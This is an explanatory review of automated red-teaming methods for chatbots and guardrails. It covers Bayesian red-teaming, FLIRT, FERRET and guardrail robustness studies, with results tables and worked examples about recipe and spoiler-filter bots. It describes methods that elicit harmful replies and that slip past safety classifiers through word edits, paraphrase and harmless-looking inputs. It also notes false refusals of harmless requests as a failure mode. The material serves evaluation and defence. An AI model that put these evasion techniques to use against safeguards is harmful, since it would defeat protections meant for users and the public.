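For the pie question, Δ is 0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.30 and σ is 0.20, so Δ/σ is 1.5. The expected improvement is 0.30 × 0.933 + 0.20 × 0.130, or about 0.31, and the search sends this question to the chatbot.

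Without the penalty, L⁺ would be 0 and the question about rolls would rank first with 0.40, even though it nearly copies an earlier success. The soup question has the lowest mean but ranks above the rolls question, because the surrogate's prediction for it is so uncertain that a high score is quite possible.

Frazier describes Bayesian optimisation as best suited to problems with fewer than 20 dimensions and a few hundred tests. Lee and colleagues used 20,000 tests and sentence representations with hundreds of dimensions. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so they fitted theirs to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be unlike each other, and sent inputs in batches of ten.

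Randomness in the target's output could also make the search less effective. Expected improvement works well when repeating a test gives the same result, but other selection rules do better when results are noisy, according to *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on related methods. Most of the chatbots in Lee and colleagues' tests always gave the same reply to the same input, but many deployed chatbots do not.

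### One surrogate for the text and one for the edit

The standard version of Bayesian red-teaming only chooses inputs from a ready-made pool. The edit-based version can also replace up to three words in each input, which creates too many possibilities to rank at once, so it uses two Gaussian processes. The selector predicts the highest score that any edited version of a pool input could reach, and the editor predicts the score of a particular edited version.

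In the recipe example, the selector might choose the pie question because similar questions had led to failures after editing. The editor would then compare single-word replacements, keep the one with the highest expected improvement and repeat the step twice. Only the final version goes to the chatbot. Both surrogates train on the result, which the selector pairs with the original question and the editor pairs with the edited one.

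As in BAE, a masked language model proposes the replacements. It suggests up to 40 words for each position, and the search drops any that are improbable or a different part of speech. With up to 20 words considered at each step, the editor may compare 2,400 replacements before it queries the target. TextFooler, by contrast, has to query its target about every replacement that passes its filters.

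### Results with 20,000 queries

The main targets were the chatbots BlenderBot-3B and GODEL-large. All the chatbots tested are now outdated, so the failure rates below don't show how often a current chatbot would fail, but the comparison between search methods is still informative.

Lee and colleagues drew inputs from several pools. Two contained questions written by language models, a million by Bloom and half a million by OPT-66B. ConvAI2 (116,000 utterances) and Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) came from ordinary conversations, and BAD (63,000) came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They used a classifier trained on the BAD conversations as the judge.

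The simplest baselines sent the target random inputs or the pool's most offensive ones. Two others came from Perez and colleagues. Stochastic few-shot generation shows a language model five inputs from the pool, favouring those that drew offensive replies, and has it write another. FLIRT, another red-teaming method, updates such examples as it runs. Supervised learning trains a language model on the pool's successful inputs.

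Each cell gives the percentage of the 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B that produced a failure, followed by the Self-BLEU of those failures. "Input score" means the selector also received a classifier's rating of how offensive each input was.

| Method | Bloom | OPT-66B | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0.8 / 51.6 | 4.2 / 47.3 | 1.1 / 34.6 | 2.8 / 38.4 | 25.2 / 42.1 |
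| Bayesian, standard | 10.3 / 50.8 | 11.4 / 44.3 | 4.3 / 33.7 | 7.0 / 37.7 | 50.2 / 40.7 |
| Most offensive inputs | 7.8 / 51.9 | 41.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 34.4 | 6.5 / 37.6 | 57.2 / 40.6 |
| Bayesian, standard, with input score | 12.4 / 50.8 | 52.5 / 51.0 | 4.8 / 33.7 | 7.2 / 37.1 | 57.5 / 40.0 |
| Few-shot generation (Bloom) | 5.4 / 50.1 | 30.5 / 50.1 | 11.3 / 42.9 | 11.3 / 42.3 | 30.2 / 44.3 |
| Few-shot generation (OPT-1.3B) | 7.4 / 49.6 | 33.4 / 50.0 | 13.1 / 42.7 | 13.9 / 40.1 | 28.6 / 42.5 |
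| Supervised learning (OPT-1.3B) | 12.0 / 58.9 | 41.9 / 55.4 | 16.4 / 46.6 | 13.7 / 48.3 | 52.6 / 54.9 |
| Bayesian, edit-based | 39.1 / 48.6 | 70.8 / 46.4 | 44.0 / 33.8 | 41.3 / 35.6 | 65.2 / 39.8 |
| Bayesian, edit-based, with input score | 41.2 / 46.2 | 72.3 / 45.3 | 45.0 / 34.0 | 40.2 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 37.6 |

On the Bloom pool, the edit-based version found more than three times as many failures as the best baseline (39.1% against 12.0%), even though the baseline had far more information. Few-shot generation and supervised learning require the target's reply to every input in the pool before they start, so they used 1,020,000 queries in total on this pool.

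The 0.8% failure rate under random sampling implies that the million Bloom questions contain about 8,000 failures. The edit-based search found roughly 7,800 with a fiftieth of the queries needed to send every question. However, it takes more computing time. A run on ConvAI2 took 13 hours on one graphics processor, compared with three for the standard version. The trade-off is worthwhile when the target is slow or charges for each query, but less so when the target is small and free to run.

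Editing mattered so much because selection alone could find few failures. ConvAI2 probably contains about 1,300, so a method that only selects from it could have succeeded on at most about 6% of 20,000 queries. The standard search reached 4.3%, which is about two-thirds of the failures in the pool. The edit-based search found 8,800 failures, so most of them must have been inputs outside the pool.

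On the OPT-66B pool, the simple rule of sending the most offensive inputs did far better than the standard Bayesian search, by 41.5% to 11.4%. With the input score added, the Bayesian search beat the rule on that pool, but it only tied with the rule on ConvAI2 and led by less than one percentage point on Empathetic Dialogues and BAD.

The edit-based search also found more varied failures than the baselines, partly because Lee and colleagues set each search's repetition limit just below the Self-BLEU of the baselines it competed with. This makes the success rates fairer to compare, since the search could not raise its success rate by repeating itself, but it also means that a slightly lower Self-BLEU is not a separate achievement.

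Against GODEL-large, the edit-based search again led on most pools. The exception was BAD, where supervised learning succeeded on 53.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for the edit-based search without the input score and 53.7% with it. The successful queries from supervised learning were much more repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 59.4, compared with 42.4 and 40.1 for the two versions of the edit-based search.

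The judge also guided the search, so some of the failures might have been the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers check 500 ConvAI2 tests per method. The workers confirmed 58.5% of the failures that the judge had found for the edit-based search, compared with 38.2% for the few-shot generation baseline and 28.1% for the supervised learning baseline. By the workers' own count, the edit-based search produced 186 failures and each baseline produced 48, so the search's advantage was real even though the rates in the table are too high.

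### Success without the same meaning

Lee and colleagues do not require an edited input to mean the same as the original, because they judge a failure only by the edited input and the reply to it. If the edit produces a different question, a bad reply to that question still counts as a failure. TextFooler needs the requirement because its attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the original correctly and mislabels an edited version to which a reader would give the same label.

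If the search changes "How do I bake a cake?" to "How do I freeze a cake?" and the recipe chatbot then gives a temperature without a unit, the chatbot has a fault that its developers should fix. But this isn't evidence that a small change of wording confuses the chatbot, because the two questions ask for different things. The 39.1% success rate on the Bloom pool therefore can't be compared with TextFooler's success rates, and it doesn't measure how stable BlenderBot's behaviour is when its inputs are paraphrased.

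An edited input must still resemble something a user might write, or the failure will have little practical importance. Lee and colleagues added a fluency term to the objective, which lowered the inputs' average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, from 133 to 94 without reducing the success rate or variety. However, they tested it only with the standard version, which selects existing texts, and clumsy wording is more likely in the version that replaces words.

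### Harmless-looking inputs

Offensive inputs tend to produce offensive exchanges, but the link is fairly weak. Across four pools, the correlation between the input's score and the judge's score ranged from 0.24 for Bloom to 0.46 for OPT-66B. A linear relationship with the input's score therefore accounts for only 6% to 21% of the variation in the judge's score (the squares of these correlations).

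The chatbot tests overstate how well an offensive input predicts an offensive reply, because the judge read the input and reply together, so a rude question could raise the score of a polite answer. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues used recorded GPT-3 continuations of text prompts, with toxicity scores for the continuations alone. The most toxic prompts led to toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random prompts.

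In that test, adding the input score to the standard Bayesian search still raised the success rate from 50.6% to 59.1%. This is probably because a surrogate model can learn from the results that the most toxic prompts are a poor choice, whereas a fixed rule keeps selecting them.

A tester who sends only offensive inputs will miss most of the failures in a large pool, because harmless-looking inputs fail less often but are far more numerous. The 20,000 most offensive Bloom questions produced about 1,560 failures, nearly ten times the random rate, but about 6,400 of the estimated 8,000 failures were among the other questions. When Lee and colleagues removed every question that the classifier considered offensive, the random failure rate fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%.

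When offensive inputs were excluded both before and after editing, the success rate of the edit-based search with the input score fell from 41.2% to 15.6% of queries for Bloom and from 45.0% to 21.2% for ConvAI2. The search still found nearly three times as many failures as the best baseline on each pool. An operator who screened only users' messages, using the same classifier, would not have blocked any of these inputs.

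Human testers may neglect such inputs. Perez and colleagues classified 36% of paid human testers' questions as offensive, compared with 2.3% of those that a language model wrote without any training for the task. The model's half a million questions still drew 18,444 offensive replies.

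## FLIRT: red-teaming with examples updated by feedback

*FLIRT* (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming; Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new test prompts, whereas Bayesian red-teaming chooses and edits existing inputs. The prompt for this tester model contains a short list of earlier test prompts as in-context examples. When a new test prompt makes the target fail, it can replace an example on the list, and the tester model then imitates it.

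SICO and FLIRT both search for good in-context examples, but SICO edits the wording of its examples, while FLIRT replaces whole examples. SICO gives its examples to the model whose output a detector will score, whereas FLIRT gives its examples only to the tester model, and the target receives just the resulting test prompt. SICO produces one reusable prompt, and FLIRT produces a collection of inputs that made the target fail.

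### Examples from a fixed pool

FLIRT's main predecessor is the stochastic few-shot method of Perez and colleagues, one of the baselines for Bayesian red-teaming. It drew its five examples for each new question from a fixed pool, the half a million questions that a language model had written from an instruction alone. The chance of drawing a question x was proportional to

e^(r(x)/T)

where r(x) is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply to x was offensive. T, the temperature, controls how selective the draw is, and Perez and colleagues set it to 0.1. The draw therefore favoured a question with an r of 0.9 over one with an r of 0.1 by about 3,000 to 1. With T at 1, the ratio would have been only 2.2 to 1.

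The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the original ones and were about as varied. But the pool never changes, so a new question cannot become an example even if it works better than every question in the pool. Changing the temperature also cannot add successful questions to a pool that has none.

### How the list changes

FLIRT begins with a few hand-written examples, called seeds. The tester model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. If the judge counts the response as a failure, an update rule determines whether the new prompt joins the list of examples.

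Suppose a tester wants questions that make a recipe chatbot give an oven temperature without a unit. The list contains three questions, with invented scores for the chatbot's replies: "How hot should the oven be for a pie?" (0.90), "How long do I roast carrots?" (0.60) and "How do I bake rolls?" (0.70). The tester model then writes "How hot should the oven be for a tart?", and the reply scores 0.95.

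The queue rule removes the oldest example, the pie question, and adds the tart question to the end of the list. After three successes, none of the hand-written questions are left, so the tests may drift from their original purpose.

The stack rule changes only the last place on the list. The tart question replaces the one about rolls, and the next success will replace the tart question. The pie and carrot questions stay for the whole run.

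The scoring rule considers the current list and every list that results from exchanging one old question for the new one. It keeps the list X with the highest value of

Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

where each O is an objective and each λ is its weight. The effectiveness objective adds up the judge's scores for the outputs that the examples produced. The diversity objective uses a sentence encoder to measure the similarity of each pair of examples, subtracts it from 1, and adds up the results.

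Suppose the pie and tart questions have a similarity of 0.9, the rolls question has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and the carrot question has a similarity of 0.4 to all the others. The possible lists then score as follows:

| The tart question replaces | Effectiveness | Diversity | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.20 | 1.70 | 3.90 |
| Pie | 2.25 | 1.70 | 3.95 |
| Carrots | 2.55 | 1.10 | 3.65 |
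| Rolls | 2.45 | 1.30 | 3.75 |

If effectiveness is the only objective, the rule removes the carrot question, which has the lowest score. Two of the three remaining questions are then almost the same. If diversity has equal weight, the rule instead removes the pie question, which nearly duplicates the tart question.

Scoring-LIFO combines scoring with a last-in, first-out (LIFO) stack. It replaces only the last example in the list, and normally only if the replacement raises the score. If the list stays the same for several iterations, it replaces the last example anyway.

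None of these rules measures how well a list works as a prompt. SICO checks this by having the model write 32 new texts, whereas FLIRT assumes that successful examples will lead the tester model to write more successful tests. FLIRT therefore needs only one query to the target per iteration.

### Success and repetition

Mehrabi and colleagues mainly tested image generators. Their targets were Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures. The tester model was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Each run had 1,000 iterations and started from one of three seed sets, each with an instruction and four examples. A test succeeded if either of two image classifiers rated the picture unsafe.

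For comparison, the researchers ran the stochastic few-shot method with a pool of 1,000 prompts and had it write 1,000 more. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the percentage of unique prompts, averaged over the seed sets. The scoring rule optimised only for effectiveness.

| Target | Queue | Stack | Scoring | Combined | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 54.2 / 40.3 | 63.1 / 94.2 | 85.2 / 57.1 | 69.7 / 97.3 | 33.6 / 97.8 |
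| Weak safety | 61.6 / 46.9 | 61.3 / 96.6 | 79.4 / 71.6 | 68.2 / 97.1 | 34.4 / 97.3 |
| Medium safety | 54.7 / 66.8 | 49.8 / 96.8 | 90.8 / 30.8 | 56.3 / 95.1 | 23.9 / 98.7 |
| Strong safety | 67.3 / 33.3 | 38.8 / 96.3 | 84.6 / 38.1 | 41.8 / 91.9 | 18.6 / 99.1 |
| Maximum safety | 46.7 / 47.3 | 33.3 / 97.2 | 41.0 / 88.8 | 34.6 / 96.8 | 14.1 / 98.0 |

The scoring rule had the highest success rate on every target except the most protected one, but its prompts were often repetitive. Once a strong prompt is on the list, the tester model writes close copies of it, which also score well and replace weaker but different examples. As the list becomes more uniform, so do the new prompts. The stack rule limits this by keeping all but one of the seeds.

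The success rate counts every repeat, so it can be a poor guide to how many different failures a method found. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the scoring rule averaged 852 successes per 1,000 prompts, but only 571 of the prompts, successful or not, were distinct. The combined rule had only 697 successes, but at least 670 of them were distinct, even if all 303 unsuccessful prompts were distinct too. It therefore found more distinct failures than the scoring rule, although its success rate was 15.5 percentage points lower.

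The contrast is sharper on the medium-safety version. The scoring rule had a success rate of 90.8% and found between 216 and 308 distinct successful prompts. Stochastic few-shot generation had a success rate of 23.9% but found between 226 and 239, so the scoring rule may not have found more than it did.

Even these counts may overstate the variety, because the pie and tart questions would count as two unique prompts. Self-BLEU would at least reflect their shared wording.

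The amount of repetition also depends on the tester model. On the weak-safety version, with one seed set, the scoring rule reached 86.6% success with BLOOM as the tester, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. With Falcon, a larger model, it reached 95.4% success, and 90.5% of the prompts were unique.

Giving weight to the diversity objective produced more unique prompts but fewer successes. The objective compares only the examples currently on the list, so it does not penalise a new prompt for repeating one that has been removed. Lee and colleagues' Bayesian search, by contrast, compared each candidate with a sample of the search's earlier failures.

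Mehrabi and colleagues also tried an objective that favours prompts with low toxicity scores. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, it cut the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%, but the success rate also fell, from 93.2% to 53.6%. As with Bayesian red-teaming, many failures came from inputs that would have passed a filter on users' messages.

### How much the seeds matter

FLIRT started with an advantage over stochastic few-shot generation. Its seeds were prompts that people had written to make the target fail, while the earlier method generated its pool from the instruction alone. That pool was also 500 times smaller than the one Perez and colleagues had used, although a larger pool would have needed far more queries.

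In another test, Mehrabi and colleagues varied how many of the four seeds made ordinary Stable Diffusion fail. With two such seeds, the scoring rule succeeded more than 90% of the time. With none, the scoring and combined rules both still succeeded more than 40% of the time, compared with an average of 33.6% for the earlier method. The feedback loop can therefore find failures without starting from a successful example, but much of its lead in the main results probably came from the seeds.

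The wording of the seeds also affected the success rate. With detailed instructions and examples, the scoring rule succeeded 93.2% of the time on ordinary Stable Diffusion. Using less detailed examples reduced this to 79.3%, and making the instruction less detailed as well reduced it to 69.5%.

The choice of seeds also makes some of the differences between rules hard to interpret. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the average success rates of the stack and combined rules differed by 6.6 percentage points, which is small compared with their standard deviations across the three seed sets (26.7 and 17.9 points, respectively).

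Many of FLIRT's prompts had little overlap with any of its seeds. For comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues made 1,000 prompts by substituting words and adding or removing sentences in the seeds, and nearly all of these kept much of the original wording. They did not report how often the edited seeds succeeded, so the comparison shows only that FLIRT explores more widely.

FLIRT also worked on a text generator. With GPT-Neo as both tester and target, the combined rule elicited toxic text 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for stochastic few-shot generation, and 95.3% of its prompts were unique. The scoring rule reached 50.9%, so in this test the combined rule increased variety without lowering the success rate.

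### Transfer and errors by the judge

Mehrabi and colleagues tested transfer by taking prompts that had succeeded against one image generator and trying them on the others. Of the prompts that worked on ordinary Stable Diffusion, 93.8% also worked on the weak-safety version and 54.7% on the maximum-safety version. Of those that worked on the maximum-safety version, 86.7% also worked on the ordinary one.

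These rates are high partly because all five targets are versions of the same model, and they do not measure whether the prompts would work on an unrelated image generator. If the test included duplicates, one prompt that transferred well could also have been counted hundreds of times, distorting the rates.

The researchers also tested FLIRT with an unreliable judge by randomly reversing some of the judge's labels. The scoring rule's success rate was 89.0% with 5% of the labels reversed, 87.9% with 10% and 77.6% with 20%. It remained well above the rate for stochastic few-shot generation, which was 40.5% with 20% reversed.

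The drop to 77.6% may come more from how success was measured than from a worse search. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would turn a true success rate of 93.2% into a measured rate of about 76%, and a true rate of 33.6% into about 40%, both close to the reported results. If the researchers calculated success from the altered labels, the noise may hardly have harmed the search.

Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones. Suppose the recipe chatbot's judge wrongly counts every mention of a slow cooker as a missing unit. Questions about slow cookers would then score highly, join the list and lead the tester model to write more of them. Reversing labels at random doesn't create a consistent mistake that the search could reinforce.

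Perez and colleagues recommend using a flawed judge only to find possible failures, which people or other classifiers then check. Mehrabi and colleagues used the same two image classifiers to guide the search and to count its successes, so their results don't show how many of the pictures a person would consider unsafe.

### Amazon's use of FLIRT

In a report on its Nova models, which work with text, images and video, Amazon (2025) describes adapting FLIRT to supplement human testing. Human evaluators first found prompts that might break one of the company's rules for responsible AI. For each area, such as safety, fairness or privacy, a language model used some of these prompts as examples to write more. The successful new prompts became examples for the next round. Amazon extended the process to conversations, several languages and other media, but its description gives no success rates.

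Amazon also used the process to look for false refusals, where a chatbot declines a harmless request. A tester might start with "How do I kill weeds in a gravel path?" and collect similar questions that the chatbot wrongly refuses. The loop can stay the same, but the judge has to confirm both that the chatbot refused and that the request was harmless. If it checked only for refusals, the search could drift towards harmful requests, which the chatbot is right to refuse.

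For Nova 2, the successor models, Amazon upgraded the framework to cover agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of actions. The company also continued to use its own human testers and outside specialists.

### The 4.8% success rate in FERRET

FLIRT had much lower success rates in a later comparison. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) introduced a red-teaming method from Meta that writes whole conversations containing text and images. The paper used FLIRT as a baseline against three chatbots, with the safety classifier LlamaGuard as the judge. FLIRT's success rates were 12.8% on Llama Maverick, 12.1% on GPT-4o and 9.8% on Claude Haiku.

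Experts trained on the relevant content policies then labelled 250 of FLIRT's exchanges with Llama Maverick and found violations in 4.8% of them, or 12 exchanges. LlamaGuard's figure for the full set was 12.8%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge's errors can produce such a gap:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

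Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. If the true rate was 4.8% and LlamaGuard recognised 90% of real violations, flagging about 9% of the harmless exchanges would be enough to produce a measured rate of 12.8%.

The judge's errors can also differ between methods. For FERRET's longer conversations with the same chatbot, the experts found a higher rate of violations than LlamaGuard did (27.4% compared with 21.7%). LlamaGuard therefore seems to have overestimated FLIRT's success and underestimated FERRET's, although the experts labelled only a sample of each.

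FLIRT's success rates of 85.2% in 2023 and 4.8% in 2026 estimate different things, so they do not show that it became less effective. The 2023 figure is the share of prompts that led an image generator to produce a picture that either of two classifiers rated as unsafe. The 2026 figure is the share of exchanges in which experts decided that a chatbot had broken a written policy. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately, so better judges alone would not make these two comparable.

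The 2026 tests also used a different tester model, different seeds and shorter runs, with 100 iterations for each combination of policy and image technique. The FERRET paper doesn't state which of FLIRT's update rules it used. In the 2023 tests, changing the update rule alone raised the success rate on ordinary Stable Diffusion from 54.2% to 85.2%.

The fairest comparison is between FLIRT and a version of FERRET limited to a single exchange, since both were tested with the same chatbot, policies and human experts. The experts found violations in 15 of 250 FERRET exchanges, compared with 12 for FLIRT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

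FERRET also tests FLIRT's assumption that successful examples lead to more successes. When the tester model received only examples that had succeeded, FERRET's success rate on Llama Maverick was 33.0%. It was 21.7% with a random mixture of successes and failures, and 16.2% with failures alone. These results support the assumption, but the paper doesn't report how varied the tests were under each condition, so some of the gain may have come from repeating what had worked before.

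## Whether the results apply to safety classifiers

Lu and colleagues tested SICO against six AI-text detectors but no safety classifier, and no other published study seems to have applied SICO itself to one. Its success against detectors does not show that it would also get text past a safety classifier or defeat chatbots' safeguards, because detectors look for something different.

### Origin and meaning

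Suppose a film forum bans machine-written posts and also bans plot spoilers. An AI-text detector enforces the first rule. A spoiler filter, which judges content as a safety classifier does, enforces the second. A member has a language model write three posts about the same film:

| Post | Who wrote it | Does it reveal the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| "It is ultimately revealed that the gardener is the thief" | A language model, and it shows | Yes |
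| "So it turns out the gardener is the thief" | A language model, but it doesn't show | Yes |
| "Keep an eye on the staff in this one" | A language model, but it doesn't show | Hardly |

Rewording hides the second post's origin without changing its message, because the clues to a text's origin lie in its wording. A person could also have typed exactly the same sentence, in which case the correct label would be "human", so no detector given only the text can label both cases correctly.

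The spoiler filter is meant to detect what a post says, which a faithful rewording has to keep. The first two posts both reveal who the thief is, so they should get the same label, and passing the second is an avoidable mistake. The third post may pass the filter, but it reveals little.

A search like SICO would also behave differently with a spoiler filter as its proxy. SICO's utility depends only on the proxy's scores. An AI-text detector gives low scores to almost any content that sounds human, but the easiest way to get a low score from a spoiler filter is to leave out the ending. The search would then count a post such as "Lovely film, bring tissues" as a complete success. Human raters would have to check that each post still gave the ending away, a much stricter test than Lu and colleagues' requirement that an answer only be relevant.

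Labels based on a text's meaning depend on a policy and a context. Under a policy against spoilers, for example, "The gardener is the thief" breaks no rule in a thread for people who have seen the film, and two moderators may disagree about whether a hint counts as a spoiler.

### The conditions for a safeguard to fail

A text needs to be misclassified only once to evade a detector, but a chatbot usually has several safeguards. A harmful request succeeds only if the model complies, every classifier that checks the exchange misses it, and the answer is still useful to the person who asked.

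Suppose a film site's chatbot must not reveal endings. One filter checks users' questions and another checks the replies. Testers write 1,000 roundabout questions about endings and get these invented results:

| Condition | Rate when tested separately | Rate when all earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| The first filter misses the question | 20% | 20% |
| The chatbot complies | 30% | 60% |
| The second filter misses the reply | 10% | 50% |
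| The reply makes the ending clear | 50% | 30% |
| All four | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the separate rates predicts three successes in 1,000 questions, but this assumes the four events are independent. A question vague enough to get past the first filter is also more likely to get past the chatbot's training, and it tends to draw a vague reply that the second filter misses. The rates in the last column account for this dependence and give 18 successes, six times as many. Vagueness also reduces the chance of success in one way, because a vaguer reply is less likely to tell anyone the ending.

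Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found such dependence among the classifiers that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Two of the classifiers were built from separate language models, and another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The two language-model classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the larger of them and the probe did. A second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and pairing the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attempts than pairing the two language-model classifiers.

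The same researchers measured how much evading a classifier can reduce the quality of a model's answers. They applied two methods of getting past their older classifiers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. They warn that the large difference between the two methods suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

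A draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also rates the severity of an evasion largely by its usefulness. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scheme gives most weight to capability gain, meaning how much more an attacker can do than with tools already available. An evasion that only provides what people can easily get elsewhere scores zero on that measure.

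### Surface cues

A safety classifier is meant to judge meaning, but it may rely on particular words instead, because training reinforces any feature that separates harmful from harmless examples. TextFooler had already exposed this weakness in sentiment classifiers, which are also meant to judge meaning. Published studies have found that word-level changes can also lower guardrail models' detection rates.

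*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether ordinary paraphrasing changes the labels that six guardrail models from Meta, IBM and Google assign. One model gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both replies are polite refusals, so the second label is wrong, and the word "unsafe" may have caused the error.

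In the main test, a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote several paraphrases of each chatbot reply and discarded those it judged to have a different meaning. Of the replies that a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75%, depending on the guardrail, had at least one paraphrase that the same guardrail rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a guardrail had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

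These results are evidence that faithful rewording can change a safety label. However, a reply counted if any one of its several paraphrases changed the label, so the percentages overstate how often a single paraphrase would get through. Several of the percentages for unsafe replies are also round numbers (50%, 60% and 75%), which suggests that there were few unsafe replies.

Some paraphrases may not have been faithful either. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the threshold they used, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. The share could be higher for real paraphrases, which are more alike than the rated pairs.

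In a related test with unusual writing styles, one guardrail's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence allows authorised people in, so part of the increase may reflect a difference in meaning.

### A drop from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that every model did worse on the new prompts.

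The two sets contain different proportions of harmless text, which makes the comparison misleading for some models. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that passes nearly everything gets a much better score on the public set. Young's totals make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates are ranges because Young does not report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately:

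| Model | Accuracy: public / new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but about a third of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless public prompts.

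Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set, so chance cannot explain a fall of 57.2 points. But that margin assumes the 145 prompts are a random sample of unfamiliar requests. In fact, more than half belong to two categories, and Young acknowledges that the people who wrote them may have favoured styles they expected to work. The counts in the study's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, so at least one count is wrong.

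Some of the labels are debatable too. The prompts that a guardrail was supposed to block include the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", which many people would want a chatbot to answer, and a request for a late refund after a grandmother's death, which a guardrail trained to block dangerous content would not be expected to flag. The annotators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this only shows that they applied the same standard. Part of the drop may reflect a difference in policy between the labels and the guardrails.

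Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, a problem known as contamination, but says that the study cannot prove it. The prompts also differ in style. Most of the public ones are openly harmful requests, while many of the new ones place the request in a plausible everyday or professional setting. A model that had seen neither set could still do worse on the new prompts for that reason.

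To tell the explanations apart, a tester could write new prompts as blunt as the public ones. Memorisation of the public prompts would be an unlikely explanation if Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new ones, and a more likely one if it caught far fewer.

Young also ran Qwen3Guard with seven different sets of instructions and found that its accuracy varied by only one percentage point. Young takes this as a sign that the model understands harm, but the test prompts were the same each time, so a model that had memorised them would have been just as consistent.

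Two of the guardrails are themselves language models, and in 11.1% and 13.6% of cases they answered the prompt instead of labelling it, a failure that has no equivalent in an ordinary classifier. Given a prompt for a role-play with a customer who had a special right to unlimited returns, one guardrail generated a shop assistant's reply requesting the order number. An operator has to decide what the system should do when a guardrail gives no label.

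Young sent each prompt as a single message. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-message tests, and refusal rates in general, may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Newer tests and their false alarms

Other tests confirm that a guardrail's performance depends heavily on the kind of content it checks. LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught only 22% of Young's harmful prompts, caught 85% of one collection of violations in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), with false alarms on 9% of acceptable cases. When the violations were instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, it caught 54%, with false alarms on 10%. *UniGuard* (2026) found that a guardrail built for agents did well on agent tests but less well on written policies, while one built for policies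 failed on an agent test.

A model can even err in opposite directions on different tests. In Young's tests, Google's two ShieldGemma models allowed about 95% of harmless prompts but missed most harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 guardrails, found that ShieldGemma models were far more likely to block harmless text than to miss harmful text.

Sometimes a classifier gives unfamiliar harmful text higher scores than harmless text but still misses it because the threshold is too high. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a small guardrail on three unfamiliar families of harmful prompts. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught every prompt in two families and none of the 60 in the third, whose scores averaged 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. In practice, an operator would have to choose the lower threshold without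 seeing these results.

Anthropic's system performs much better within a narrow area. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the latest version for about 1,736 hours. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. When run on a month of real traffic, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. By comparison, Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 8.8% of Young's harmless prompts. Anthropic's classifiers can avoid false alarms more easily, however, because few ordinary conversations involve topics close to weapons.

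The improvement over Anthropic's earlier systems is less certain than it looks from the figures. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous design. At that rate, they would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time.

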